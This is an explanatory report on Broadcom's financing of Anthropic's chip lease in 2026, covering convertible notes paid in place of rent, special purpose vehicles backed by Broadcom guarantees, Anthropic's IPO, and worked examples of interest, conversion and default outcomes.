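# Broadcom's $42 Billion Financing of Anthropic's Chips and the Question of Circular Vendor Financing

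## The companies, the chips and the sequence of deals

Broadcom is an American semiconductor company that supplies AI chips to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Anthropic may pay up to $42 billion of the rent on those chips with its own debt instead of cash. Broadcom would then hold notes, which are promises of later repayment that can also turn into Anthropic shares. Banks and other lenders are financing more chips for Anthropic, and Broadcom has guaranteed part of that debt. These arrangements are usually called vendor financing, in which a supplier gives a customer credit, or supports credit from someone else, so that the customer can acquire the supplier's goods. The practice is old and often harmless, but it obscures how much of the demand for Broadcom's chips would exist without Broadcom's credit and how much Broadcom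 would lose if Anthropic could not pay.

The arrangement looks odder still because Anthropic is not short of money. In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined the company's S-1, the registration statement a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, but had committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing. Anthropic can therefore make its computing payments for quite a while, but it cannot yet cover the full commitment.

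Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, through notes that Anthropic can sell, to lease chips. The agreement became public in October, six months after it was made. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story of October 1, reports that Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of computing capacity and that the notes could cover about a third of it. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it did not expect to sell any notes before its initial public offering (IPO). A common short version of the story, that Broadcom lent Anthropic $42 billion in October to buy chips, gets the date wrong and mistakes a lease for a purchase and a borrowing limit for money already lent.

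### Who does what

The chip at the centre of the lease is the TPU, or tensor processing unit, which Google designed for AI work. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes how the companies divide the work. Google owns the architecture and the software that runs on it. Broadcom turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can make, and supplies the high-speed data links, power management and packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chips. Broadcom also sells the networking equipment that connects thousands of them into one system.

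Broadcom calls the custom AI chips it supplies XPUs, and some of the deal documents use that term where Anthropic writes TPU. The financing Broadcom announced in October 2026 is for XPUs but is part of the April TPU agreement, so the two terms probably refer to the same hardware here.

Broadcom's position therefore depends on Google as well as Anthropic. In a filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of Google's TPUs. A second agreement covers networking and other components for Google's AI racks and runs up to 2031.

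Anthropic needs computing power to train Claude and to run the trained model for customers. TPUs are one of three kinds of hardware it uses for this, alongside Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors, and Amazon remains its main cloud provider. According to Verdict, Anthropic gets some of the new TPU capacity as a service from Google Cloud and the rest through access to Google-built TPUs that Broadcom supplies. The notes and guarantees are part of the Broadcom arrangement. Most of Anthropic's large partners provide cloud infrastructure and help distribute Claude. Broadcom supplies hardware, leases equipment and provides finance, and Anthropic's prospectus lists "potential conflicts of interest" arising from that combination.

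### The financial terms, by way of an oven

The contracts combine several ordinary financial devices, and a bakery that needs an oven is enough to show how each one works.

Suppose the oven costs $900. Under a lease, the owner still owns the oven and the bakery pays to use it, say $20 a month for five years, or $1,200 in all. At the end, the oven goes back to the owner unless the contract lets the bakery keep it. Although the bakery has not bought the oven, it has taken on something very like a debt, because it owes the rent whether or not the bread sells.

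Now suppose the oven's maker rents it to the bakery and, for one month's $20 rent, accepts a note, which is a written promise to pay later. At 10 percent interest, the bakery owes $22 after a year. The note is convertible if the maker can choose to be repaid in shares of the bakery at a price fixed in the contract. At $2 a share, $22 converts into 11 shares. If the shares are trading at $5 by then, the maker converts and has stock worth $55. If they are trading at $1, the stock would be worth only $11, so the maker waits for the $22 in cash. But a bakery whose shares have collapsed is also more likely to miss the payment.

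The maker can also sell the oven without lending anything. Someone creates a company for this one transaction, called a special purpose vehicle (SPV). The SPV borrows $900, pays the maker $900 in cash, leases the oven to the bakery and uses the rent to repay its lenders. The oven is the lenders' collateral, so they can take it and sell it if the rent stops. Some lenders have a right to be repaid before others. In this example, $700 of the debt is senior, or first-lien (a lien is a legal claim on an asset), and $200 is junior, or second-lien. If the bakery fails and the oven sells for $750, the senior lenders get back their $700 and the junior lenders get $50. If it sells for $600, the senior lenders lose $100 and the junior lenders get nothing. Junior lenders ask for higher interest because of this risk.

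Banks may hesitate to lend even senior money against an oven they don't know how to resell. The maker can solve this problem with a residual value guarantee, which is narrower than a general promise to pay if the borrower does not. The maker pays only if the bakery has stopped paying and the oven is worth too little to repay the lenders whom the guarantee covers. If the guarantee covers the senior lenders and the oven sells for $100 less than they are owed, at $600, the maker pays them that $100 and owes the junior lenders nothing. It has then given back $100 of the full $900 it received on the first day.

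Broadcom has agreed to both arrangements with Anthropic. Under the note agreement, Broadcom would wait to collect the rent it is owed. Outside lenders fund the SPVs, and Broadcom backs some of them.

### From March to October 2026

The first deal was a Note Purchase Agreement between Anthropic and Broadcom for a total of $42 billion, effective March 31, 2026. Almost nobody outside the companies knew about it at the time. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreement, which Anthropic later attached to its S-1 as an exhibit. The notes can be used only in place of the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under a separate equipment lease. KSL reported that Anthropic also deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April, in connection with the notes.

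On April 6, six days after the agreement took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity, which it expected to start coming online in 2027. (The industry measures data centres by the electric power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called it "our most significant compute commitment to date". To make the commercial case, the company reported that its annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, from about $9 billion to over $30 billion. It also counted more than 1,000 businesses that each paid it upwards of $1 million a year. Anthropic did not mention in the announcement that it might pay some of the rent in notes.

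Broadcom's securities filing of the same day put the new capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts, which Tom's Hardware counts as additional to the 1 gigawatt already due in 2026 under an earlier agreement with Google Cloud. The 3.5 gigawatts is not a firm order, because the filing made Anthropic's use of the new capacity depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success. According to Verdict, the companies were discussing the deployment with operational and financial partners. Broadcom gave no dollar amounts, but analysts at the bank Mizuho had already estimated that it would take in $42 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2027. That revenue estimate is separate from the ceiling on the notes, which is also $42 billion.

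The financial partners became involved in June, when a first SPV (the June vehicle) raised about $35 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic.

The notes became public only in the autumn, through a leak. By September 29, Nolan (2026) was describing a copy of the prospectus, which Anthropic had not yet published, in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. Two days later, Reuters reported the $42 billion figure, the size of the lease and Broadcom's right to name a financing partner. Many later accounts date the deal from that story. Reuters also reported that Anthropic should become the largest customer of Broadcom's chip design business in 2027, which is a good part of why investors paid attention.

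On October 26, Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits, which let anyone read most of the note agreement. Anthropic blacked out much of its commercial contracts, including the price of each pod of chips and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares, saying the information was confidential and not material. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still had blanks for the share price and the number of shares.

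On the same day, a group of lenders announced a second, larger SPV, the October vehicle, with $63 billion of financing. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the SPV buys Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. Three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, the investment firm Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, and Broadcom is providing "residual value support" equal to the first-lien debt. Deliveries should begin in 2027. The press release presents the transaction as part of the capacity agreement Broadcom had announced earlier, so the $63 billion pays for chips Anthropic had already arranged to use rather than for a new order on top of April's.

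### The IPO

Anthropic completed its IPO on November 20, 2026, selling more shares at a higher price than it had proposed three days earlier. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised up to about $64 billion. On the evening of November 18, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the offering to 980 million shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective the same day. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and made the IPO the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's roughly $75 billion in June, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). The shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 and closed that day at just over $97, 17 percent above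 the offer price, even though US stock indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors, then used their option to buy another 147 million. This brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, sold for $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). About $91.6 billion of this went to Anthropic, and the rest to existing shareholders who were selling. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares privately, also at $83 each, to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. These are Class N shares, which carry no vote in most matters. Anthropic did not disclose how much Broadcom or any other buyer bought. Broadcom is now a shareholder in Anthropic as well as its supplier, prospective lender and guarantor of some of its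 chip financing.

The two sales together brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion before fees. Added to the $131 billion it already had, that makes about $249 billion. Ortutay puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power and infrastructure at $900 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months. Mowshowitz's figure is $800 billion, and the difference may come from contracts signed in between or from a wider definition. The $249 billion is about three and a half times the amount due within twelve months and a little more than a quarter of the $900 billion.

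Anthropic said it expected to sell none of the notes before its IPO closed, but its statement did not cover the period after that. The IPO has now closed. If Broadcom does take notes in place of rent, they will be convertible into shares with a daily market price.

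## Paying chip rent with convertible notes

Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease would cost about $6.3 billion a quarter if spread evenly over twenty quarters. The $42 billion of notes could then cover a third of each quarterly bill, or all of the first six bills and most of the seventh. The actual bills will probably start lower and rise, because the new capacity only begins to come online in 2027.

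### From a quarterly bill to a note

Anthropic can pay each quarterly fee in cash or by issuing Broadcom a note for the same amount. A note settles that quarter's fee, but Anthropic then owes Broadcom the note's value, plus interest, at a later date.

Broadcom never sends Anthropic any money. Rijo quotes the clause: "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash." This means that when Anthropic issues a note, it settles a bill instead of receiving cash. The clause does not stop Anthropic from repaying the notes in cash. Anthropic cannot issue notes to raise money for salaries, electricity or Amazon's chips. It apparently cannot use them for the rent on chips that belong to an SPV either, since it owes that rent to the SPV, which needs cash to repay its own lenders.

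Restricting the notes to rent does little to limit what Anthropic can fund with them. If Anthropic has set aside $1 billion for rent and then pays with a note, it can spend the $1 billion on salaries. For a company that would have paid the rent anyway, such a note is worth nearly as much as a cash loan of the same size. The restriction mainly protects Broadcom, which gives credit only against bills for its own equipment.

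A note also changes who owes Broadcom the money. An Anthropic subsidiary owes the rent, but the parent company is the party to the note agreement. The parent has the cash from the IPO, and Broadcom could receive the parent's shares on conversion. Exchanging a claim on the subsidiary for a claim on the whole company improves Broadcom's position unless the parent had already guaranteed the lease.

Broadcom may not have to hold the notes itself, since KSL reports that it could designate a financing partner. Presumably the partner, a bank or an investment fund, would take the notes and pay Broadcom its rent in cash straight away. The partner would then wait for repayment and have the right to convert the notes. Broadcom would no longer carry the credit risk unless it promised to cover the partner's losses, as it has promised to do for the senior lenders behind the October vehicle.

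### Why Anthropic expected to issue none before its IPO

Anthropic expected to sell no notes before its IPO. If it sold none, the outstanding balance was zero when the offering closed on November 20, and its disclosures don't support a later figure.

KSL gives no reason for the expectation, but timing may explain it. The notes can only be used to pay rent, and the expanded capacity does not start to arrive until 2027, so Anthropic probably had little or no rent to pay Broadcom before the IPO. If that is the reason, we can't infer from the absence of notes in 2026 whether Anthropic will want them in 2027.

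Anthropic may not want to use convertible notes soon, since it can pay its chip rent in cash for now with the roughly $249 billion it had after the IPO. Notes would let it keep that cash for something else, but whether they are worth their cost depends on how quickly its revenue grows compared with its computing bills.

### Interest that Anthropic does not pay until later

The annual rate is 9 percent on notes Anthropic issues in normal conditions and 13 percent on notes it issues during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. The name suggests a time when Anthropic has broken a term of its contracts with Broadcom and has not yet fixed the breach. As Rijo describes it, a note's rate depends on when Anthropic issues it, so a note from a normal quarter would stay at 9 percent if a breach came later.

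Each quarter, Anthropic adds this interest to the principal instead of paying it in cash, so the next quarter's interest accrues on a larger amount. Lenders call this capitalising the interest, or payment in kind. This lets a borrower keep its cash, but the debt grows faster the longer the interest goes unpaid.

A $1 billion note at 9 percent accrues 2.25 percent interest each quarter, so after three months Anthropic owes $22.5 million more, or $1.0225 billion in total. The next quarter's interest is 2.25 percent of that larger sum, or about $23.0 million. After *n* quarters the debt is $1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)ⁿ. For a 13 percent note, 0.13 replaces 0.09.

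| Time since issue | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 2 years | $1.19 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 4 years | $1.43 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

The five-year period used here is an assumption based on the length of the lease, not the notes' maturity date. Over that period, interest at 9 percent would add $450 million to each $1 billion of rent without compounding, and about $561 million with it. Compounding raises the effective cost to a little over 9.3 percent a year, or about 13.6 percent on notes from a Breach Period. The additional four percentage points on Breach Period notes add about $335 million per $1 billion of rent over five years.

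By the same arithmetic, Broadcom's claim can grow well past $42 billion if the limit applies to the notes when Anthropic issues them and not to the interest that accrues afterwards. If Anthropic issued $2.1 billion of 9 percent notes at the end of every quarter for five years, using the full $42 billion, it would owe about $52 billion at the end. If it instead paid entirely in notes from the beginning, at $6.3 billion a quarter until the $42 billion ran out, it would owe about $60 billion by the same date, because the notes would have accrued interest for longer.

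Nine percent is also a high rate for this kind of debt. Investors usually accept less interest on convertible bonds than on ordinary ones because the right to convert is valuable, but Broadcom gets both that right and 9 percent interest. The conversion terms may not be very generous, or Broadcom may have wanted a high return for the risk it took in March, when Anthropic was still private and had huge commitments. Either way, the notes look more like an expensive backup source of funding than the cheapest money Anthropic could find, at least since the IPO.

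### Repayment or shares

Anthropic can repay a note, or the debt can convert into Anthropic shares. The number of shares depends on the conversion price, which is the amount of debt Broadcom gives up for each share. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices, among other terms, in the agreements it filed.

Suppose the conversion price is $83, the same as the IPO price, and the interest converts along with the original amount. After five years, the $1 billion note has grown to $1.56 billion, which converts into about 18.8 million shares.

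Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. At that price, the 18.8 million shares would be worth about $2.10 billion, roughly $540 million more than Broadcom would get from cash repayment, so it would do better to convert. At $50, the shares would be worth only $940 million, and Broadcom would ask for its $1.56 billion in cash instead.

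Three details of the contract could change that result a great deal.

It is unclear whether the interest also converts into shares. If only the original $1 billion converts, Broadcom would get about 12 million shares, worth $1.34 billion at $111.50 each. It could have $1.56 billion in cash instead, so it would wait. The share price would have to rise above about $130 for the shares to be worth more than the cash.

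It also matters whether the conversion price is fixed. Some notes, especially those of private companies, convert at the price investors pay in a later share sale, or at a discount to it. If Broadcom's notes converted at the market price on the day, it would get $1.56 billion of shares whatever the price: 14 million shares at $111.50, or about 31 million at $50. Broadcom would not gain from a rise in the share price before conversion. Other shareholders would have more reason to worry about a fall, because Anthropic would have to issue more shares to settle the same debt.

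The calculation above assumes that Broadcom decides whether to convert, which is the usual arrangement. If Anthropic could force conversion at $83 when its shares traded at $50, Broadcom would have to accept $940 million of stock for a $1.56 billion debt. In this example, the right to decide is worth about $620 million to whichever company has it.

Conversion would dilute Anthropic's other shareholders less than the $42 billion figure suggests. At $83 a share, $42 billion would convert into about 506 million shares. The IPO price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or about 18 billion shares, so conversion would increase the share count by less than 3 percent. Five years of interest could take that to around 4 percent. A much lower conversion price would increase the dilution proportionally, so shareholders have reason to want to know the price even if Anthropic considers it immaterial.

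### When Anthropic misses a payment or breaks a term

KSL reports that, according to the prospectus, certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial portion of the lease obligations due immediately and, at the same time, limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay them. A payment default means failing to pay on time, and a performance default means breaking some other promise in the contract, such as a duty to insure the equipment or keep money in a particular account.

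Lawyers call the demand for early payment "acceleration". It is a common term in leases and loans because, without it, a landlord would have to wait for each rent payment to be missed before claiming it. But the scale here is unusual. Suppose Anthropic had paid for the first year in cash, at an even rate of $25 billion a year, and then defaulted with about $100 billion left to pay over four years. If the default made half of that due at once, Anthropic would owe $50 billion that quarter instead of the $6.3 billion it expected, and might have to pay it all in cash.

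The notes are therefore most dependable while Anthropic is healthy. With $249 billion in hand, it could pay that $50 billion and would be unlikely to miss the payment in the first place. The clause matters if Anthropic has spent most of that cash and is counting on the notes to get through a bad year. It could then lose some of its credit just as its bill grew eightfold.

The limit does not seem to apply to every breach, since a 13 percent rate for notes issued during a Breach Period would be pointless if Anthropic could never issue any then. The contracts probably make the credit more expensive after some breaches and restrict it after others. Anthropic could probably survive paying an extra 4 percentage points on a $6.3 billion note, which is about $250 million a year, but having to find tens of billions in cash within days would be much harder.

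### The deposit

The cash that Anthropic put into a restricted account for Broadcom in April 2026 resembles a tenant's security deposit. Anthropic still owns it but cannot spend it freely, and KSL reports that Anthropic may have to add more in certain circumstances.

The timing is a little strange for a loan, because Anthropic made the deposit months before it expected to issue its first note. Until it issues a note, its cash is tied up and it gets no credit from Broadcom. A likely reason is that Broadcom has to commit to making the chips long before it can collect rent on them. If Anthropic backed out in the meantime, Broadcom would have chips on order and no rent coming in, and the deposit would help cover the cost.

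A deposit also makes the credit smaller and more expensive than it appears. Suppose Anthropic had $200 million on deposit against a $1 billion note. Broadcom's net exposure would be $800 million, but Anthropic would owe interest on the full $1 billion. The first year's interest, ignoring compounding, would be $90 million, or 11.25 percent of the $800 million it could use. Any interest Anthropic earned on the deposit would reduce that cost.

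The duty to add money could matter more than the original deposit. If it applied only when Anthropic leased more equipment, it would just keep the deposit in proportion to the equipment leased. If it applied when Anthropic's finances got worse, Anthropic would have to hand over cash when it was short of cash, before any default.

### A landlord that is also a lender

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's potential conflicts of interest could cause it to lose access to the computing power it needs. It added that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could affect whether Anthropic can get enough.

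Suppose Anthropic is late with a payment and asks for three more months. A bank would mostly care about getting its money back, and might agree if it thought Anthropic would recover. A landlord with another customer waiting for the chips might prefer to end the lease. Broadcom would have both interests. It could also ask for something in return, such as a larger order for its next chips or a higher price. Anthropic would find it hard to refuse a supplier to which it already owed several billion dollars.

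The same combination could work in Anthropic's favour. If Broadcom held $20 billion of notes and a block of shares, cutting off Anthropic's chips would threaten the value of both, since Anthropic earns the money to repay the notes by running Claude on chips like these. A supplier paid entirely in cash would have less to lose. Companies list whatever might go wrong in the risk section of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that Broadcom has abused its position. But it describes a dependence that an ordinary bank loan would not create.

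Converting the notes would not give Broadcom much control over Anthropic. Under the share structure Anthropic set out just before the IPO, a company belonging to the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. The Class N shares that Broadcom bought alongside the IPO carry almost no votes. They have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares and generally convert into them when a partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer. Even if Broadcom became a large shareholder, its influence would still come from the lease, the notes and its place in the supply chain.

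### Loan, late rent or shares

News reports have mostly called the arrangement a loan. It could also be described as rent that Anthropic pays later, or as a way for Broadcom to acquire shares. The right description depends on what Anthropic and Broadcom do with the notes.

If Anthropic never issues any convertible notes, Broadcom will have lent nothing, collected its rent on time and received no shares from the agreement. Anthropic will have had a credit line it did not use. The credit line may still have helped Anthropic commit to the lease, which averages $25 billion a year. In April, Anthropic's annualised revenue had only just passed $30 billion, so promising that much without some way to postpone part of it would have been risky.

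If Anthropic pays $1 billion in rent with a note and repays $1.56 billion five years later, it is reasonable to call the note a loan, even though Broadcom never sent any money. With a cash loan, Broadcom would send Anthropic $1 billion, Anthropic would immediately send it back as rent, and five years later Anthropic would repay $1.56 billion. The first two payments cancel out, so the result is the same as with the note.

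"Late rent" is also accurate, and it better shows where Broadcom's money went. Broadcom had to pay for the chips and then wait years to collect the rent on them. How it should account for rent it has not yet received in cash is a separate question. But a note has features that late rent normally lacks. Anthropic would still owe it after returning the chips, Broadcom might pass it to a financing partner, and it can convert into shares. If the conversion price is fixed, the note also includes a claim on equity from the day Anthropic issues it. Broadcom would have had the chance to profit from a rise in the share price, even if the price never rose and it took the cash.

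If Broadcom converts, Anthropic will have paid that quarter's rent in stock instead of cash, and its other shareholders bear the cost by owning a slightly smaller part of the company. Broadcom no longer has a debt to collect, so its credit risk ends, but the value of what it holds now depends on the share price. With the 18.8 million shares from the earlier example, every $10 change in the price is worth $188 million to Broadcom. To get cash, Broadcom has to sell the shares, so the money for the chips would come from the investors who buy them.

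## Guaranteeing other lenders' money

Broadcom can also help Anthropic get chips without waiting years to be paid itself. Outside lenders pay for the racks, which are cabinets of chips and networking equipment that work as one unit. Broadcom promises to cover some of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders can then rely partly on Broadcom's credit, much as a landlord relies on a parent who co-signs a student's lease.

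While Anthropic pays its rent, the guarantee is much more comfortable for Broadcom than the notes. If Broadcom takes a $1 billion note, it defers $1 billion of rent and earns 9 percent interest. If it guarantees a $1 billion loan, the lenders put up the money and earn the interest. The difference mostly disappears in a default. If Anthropic fails and its creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, Broadcom loses $600 million on the note, before interest, or pays $600 million on the guarantee.

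The lenders want Broadcom's guarantee because Anthropic has a short financial history. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast, but that lenders have little evidence of how the company would cope with changes in technology, competition or regulation. Broadcom has operated for longer and earns money from more kinds of customers. Lenders would charge a lot to depend on Anthropic alone, but they will charge less if Broadcom has to pay when Anthropic doesn't.

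### The June vehicle

Broadcom arranged the first of these guarantees on June 8, 2026 (Apollo, 2026). The investment firm Apollo led the roughly $35 billion transaction with Blackstone. The deal pays for more than 1 gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic and is the first on the companies' AI XPV Platform, through which they hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028 for several AI developers, including OpenAI.

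The June vehicle leases racks to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent. According to Epoch AI, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt in three layers. The A1 layer is $6 billion and pays 1 percentage point more than US Treasury bonds. The A2 layer is $24 billion and pays 5.75 percent. The B layer is $4.5 billion of junior debt and pays 8.5 percent. Broadcom supports only the two A layers, which are senior debt.

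The equity, which is the owners' own money, sits below all three layers and absorbs losses before any lender does. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by capefearadvisors, an analyst who studied the companies' filings together, cites press reports of about $800 million in equity. That would be a little over 2 percent of the vehicle's funding, so it gives the lenders hardly any protection. Apollo sponsors the vehicle, holds this equity and also buys some of the senior debt.

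The lenders will release the $34.5 billion in stages. Epoch AI expects about 16 payments over a little more than a year, made as racks arrive, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. This protects the lenders if Anthropic defaults partway through. If Anthropic stopped paying after the fourth delivery, the vehicle would owe money for roughly four deliveries and own four deliveries of racks. If the lenders had paid everything on the first day, they would be owed $34.5 billion with only a quarter of the collateral in place.

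The recipient of the cash is less clear. capefearadvisors says the vehicle pays Google for the hardware, while Apollo describes capacity that uses Broadcom's XPUs and networking equipment. Both could be right if Google sells the finished racks and pays Broadcom for the chips inside them. Broadcom would then receive only part of the $34.5 billion, even though it guarantees most of the debt.

A footnote in Broadcom's quarterly report for the period to May 3 describes its promise as a backstop for a customer's lease obligations, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion (Broadcom, 2026). Journalists had estimated $30 billion to $31 billion, based on information from people who knew the terms. The footnote refers to Anthropic and Apollo only as "a customer" and "an investor partner". Another part of the report names Apollo but not Anthropic, according to capefearadvisors. Broadcom may have to make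 a payment in future and Anthropic has a lease, but neither reports the vehicle's $34.5 billion of debt as its own borrowing unless accounting rules require it to include the vehicle in its own accounts.

### Why Broadcom's ceiling rises and then falls

The maximum Broadcom could owe changes from month to month. Broadcom explains that the backstop grows as the racks go into service and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent. Before the first rack arrives, Anthropic owes no rent and Broadcom has nothing to guarantee. Each delivery then adds five years of rent to the total.

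A simplified schedule assumes that the lenders release the $30 billion of senior debt in 16 equal monthly amounts, and that the rent repays each amount in 60 equal monthly instalments, plus interest.

| Point in time | Senior debt released | Senior debt still owed |
|---|---|---|
| First release | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Eighth release | $15.0 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Sixteenth release | $30.0 billion | $26.3 billion |
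| One year later | $30.0 billion | $20.3 billion |
| Two years later | $30.0 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Three years later | $30.0 billion | $8.3 billion |

On this schedule the vehicle never owes the full $30 billion of senior debt, because Anthropic has already paid more than a year's rent on the earliest racks by the time the last ones arrive. That may be why Broadcom's disclosed maximum is $29 billion. Debt in the example peaks lower, at $26.3 billion, so the real repayments may start more slowly, or the $29 billion maximum may include some unpaid interest or just be a limit that the parties negotiated.

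The $29 billion is the most Broadcom could have to pay before it recovers anything from the collateral. US accounting rules require a guarantor to disclose this maximum, as capefearadvisors explains. Broadcom has also disclosed what would trigger a payment and the remedies it would have. It has not estimated how much those remedies would recover, which depends mostly on the price of used AI chips.

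Because of this, Broadcom's likely loss in a default can rise even as its maximum loss falls, if the chips lose value faster than Anthropic pays off the debt. At the peak in the table, the vehicle owes its senior lenders $26.3 billion. If the racks would then sell for 60 percent of the roughly $35 billion they cost, or $21 billion, a default would cost Broadcom about $5 billion. A year later the senior debt is down to $20.3 billion. But if a new generation of chips has come out and the racks would sell for only 35 percent of their cost, or about $12 billion, a default would cost Broadcom about $8 billion.

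### What the guarantee does to the interest rate

The June vehicle shows unusually clearly what a guarantee is worth, because it borrowed with and without one at the same time, for the same tenant and against the same racks. It pays 5.75 percent on the guaranteed A2 debt and 8.5 percent on the unguaranteed B debt. At the B rate, the $24 billion of A2 debt would require another $660 million of interest a year once fully borrowed, which Anthropic's rent would have to cover.

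But besides having Broadcom's guarantee, the A2 lenders get their money before the B lenders do, and they would have accepted a lower rate for that alone. To measure the guarantee's value by itself, we would need a loan that ranked first and had no support from Broadcom, and the June vehicle doesn't have one. If investors would have made such a loan at 7 percent, for example, then ranking first accounts for 1.5 points of the gap and the guarantee for 1.25, or $300 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI therefore treats the full 2.75 points as an upper bound on the value of the guarantee to investors.

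That bound comes from the interest rates on two loans that investors actually made. Without Broadcom, the vehicle would have had to raise all $34.5 billion, almost eight times the size of the B layer, from investors willing to rely only on Anthropic and the racks for repayment. Those investors might have demanded more than 8.5 percent, or the vehicle might have failed to raise the money at any reasonable rate. The guarantee could then be worth more to Anthropic than the gap in rates, because it determined how many racks the vehicle could buy.

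Epoch AI optimistically concludes from the B layer that investors will take on Anthropic's risk directly. Investors did so for $4.5 billion, or 13 percent of the debt. But even those lenders may benefit from Broadcom's involvement, since one of Broadcom's options in a default would keep the rent coming in for everyone.

### If Anthropic stops paying

Broadcom says that after a default it can either have the racks sold or take over the lease. The results are very different, especially for the junior lenders.

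Suppose the vehicle owes $30 billion to its senior lenders and $4.5 billion to its junior lenders when its racks are sold for $12 billion. (The senior balance may never get quite that high, but round numbers make the example easier to follow.) The senior lenders receive all $12 billion from the sale, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $18 billion. The junior lenders get nothing from the sale or from Broadcom, and the owners lose their equity.

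The table gives the result at other prices, ignoring unpaid interest and the cost of the sale.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $12 billion | $18 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $24 billion | $6 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2 billion |

If the used TPUs sell for between $1 billion and $30 billion, each dollar off the price costs Broadcom a dollar. The senior lenders have almost no reason to care what the TPUs are worth, as long as they trust Broadcom to pay. Broadcom might recover some money from Anthropic, since a guarantor that pays a debt can usually pursue the borrower, but it would probably have to wait alongside Anthropic's other creditors.

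If Broadcom takes over the lease instead, it pays the rent in Anthropic's place and looks for someone else to use the racks, so nobody has to sell them. The cost depends on the rent, which can be estimated from the debt. A debt *D* at an annual interest rate *r*, repaid in five equal yearly payments, costs *D* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻⁵) a year. This is about $7.1 billion for $30 billion at 5.75 percent, and about $1.1 billion for $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent. To cover both, the rent would have to be at least $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion over five years.

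If Broadcom instead finds a new tenant who will pay $5 billion a year, it has to add $3.2 billion a year itself, or $16 billion over the five years. At a 5.75 percent discount rate, those payments have a present value of about $13.6 billion, which is $4.4 billion better for Broadcom than the sale. The junior lenders get all their interest and principal instead of nothing.

If a new tenant would pay only $3 billion a year, taking over the lease would cost Broadcom the equivalent of $22 billion today, and selling would be cheaper. The two options cost the same at a new rent of about $4 billion a year. With no tenant, Broadcom would be paying $41 billion in rent, well above its $29 billion ceiling, so it would presumably take over the lease only if it had a use for the racks. Google, which designed the TPU, is an obvious candidate to rent them, as is Anthropic, which might still need the chips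 after a default and be able to afford a lower rent.

This example assumes that Broadcom would take on the whole rent, including the part that repays the junior debt, but the footnote on the backstop does not settle this. If Broadcom could pay only the senior lenders' share, the junior lenders would depend on whatever the new tenant paid beyond that. In either case, the choice of remedy seems to belong to Broadcom, which has no duty to choose the one that suits the junior lenders, and their 8.5 percent rate partly compensates them for that risk.

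### The October vehicle

The financing that the lenders announced on October 26 is nearly twice as large, at $63 billion, and depends less on Broadcom's support. The announcement left out the split between senior and junior debt, but KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion to finance Broadcom AI*, a Reuters story, puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, citing two people familiar with the matter. Broadcom supports an amount equal to the senior debt, which leaves about $19.5 billion without support, more than four times as much as in June.

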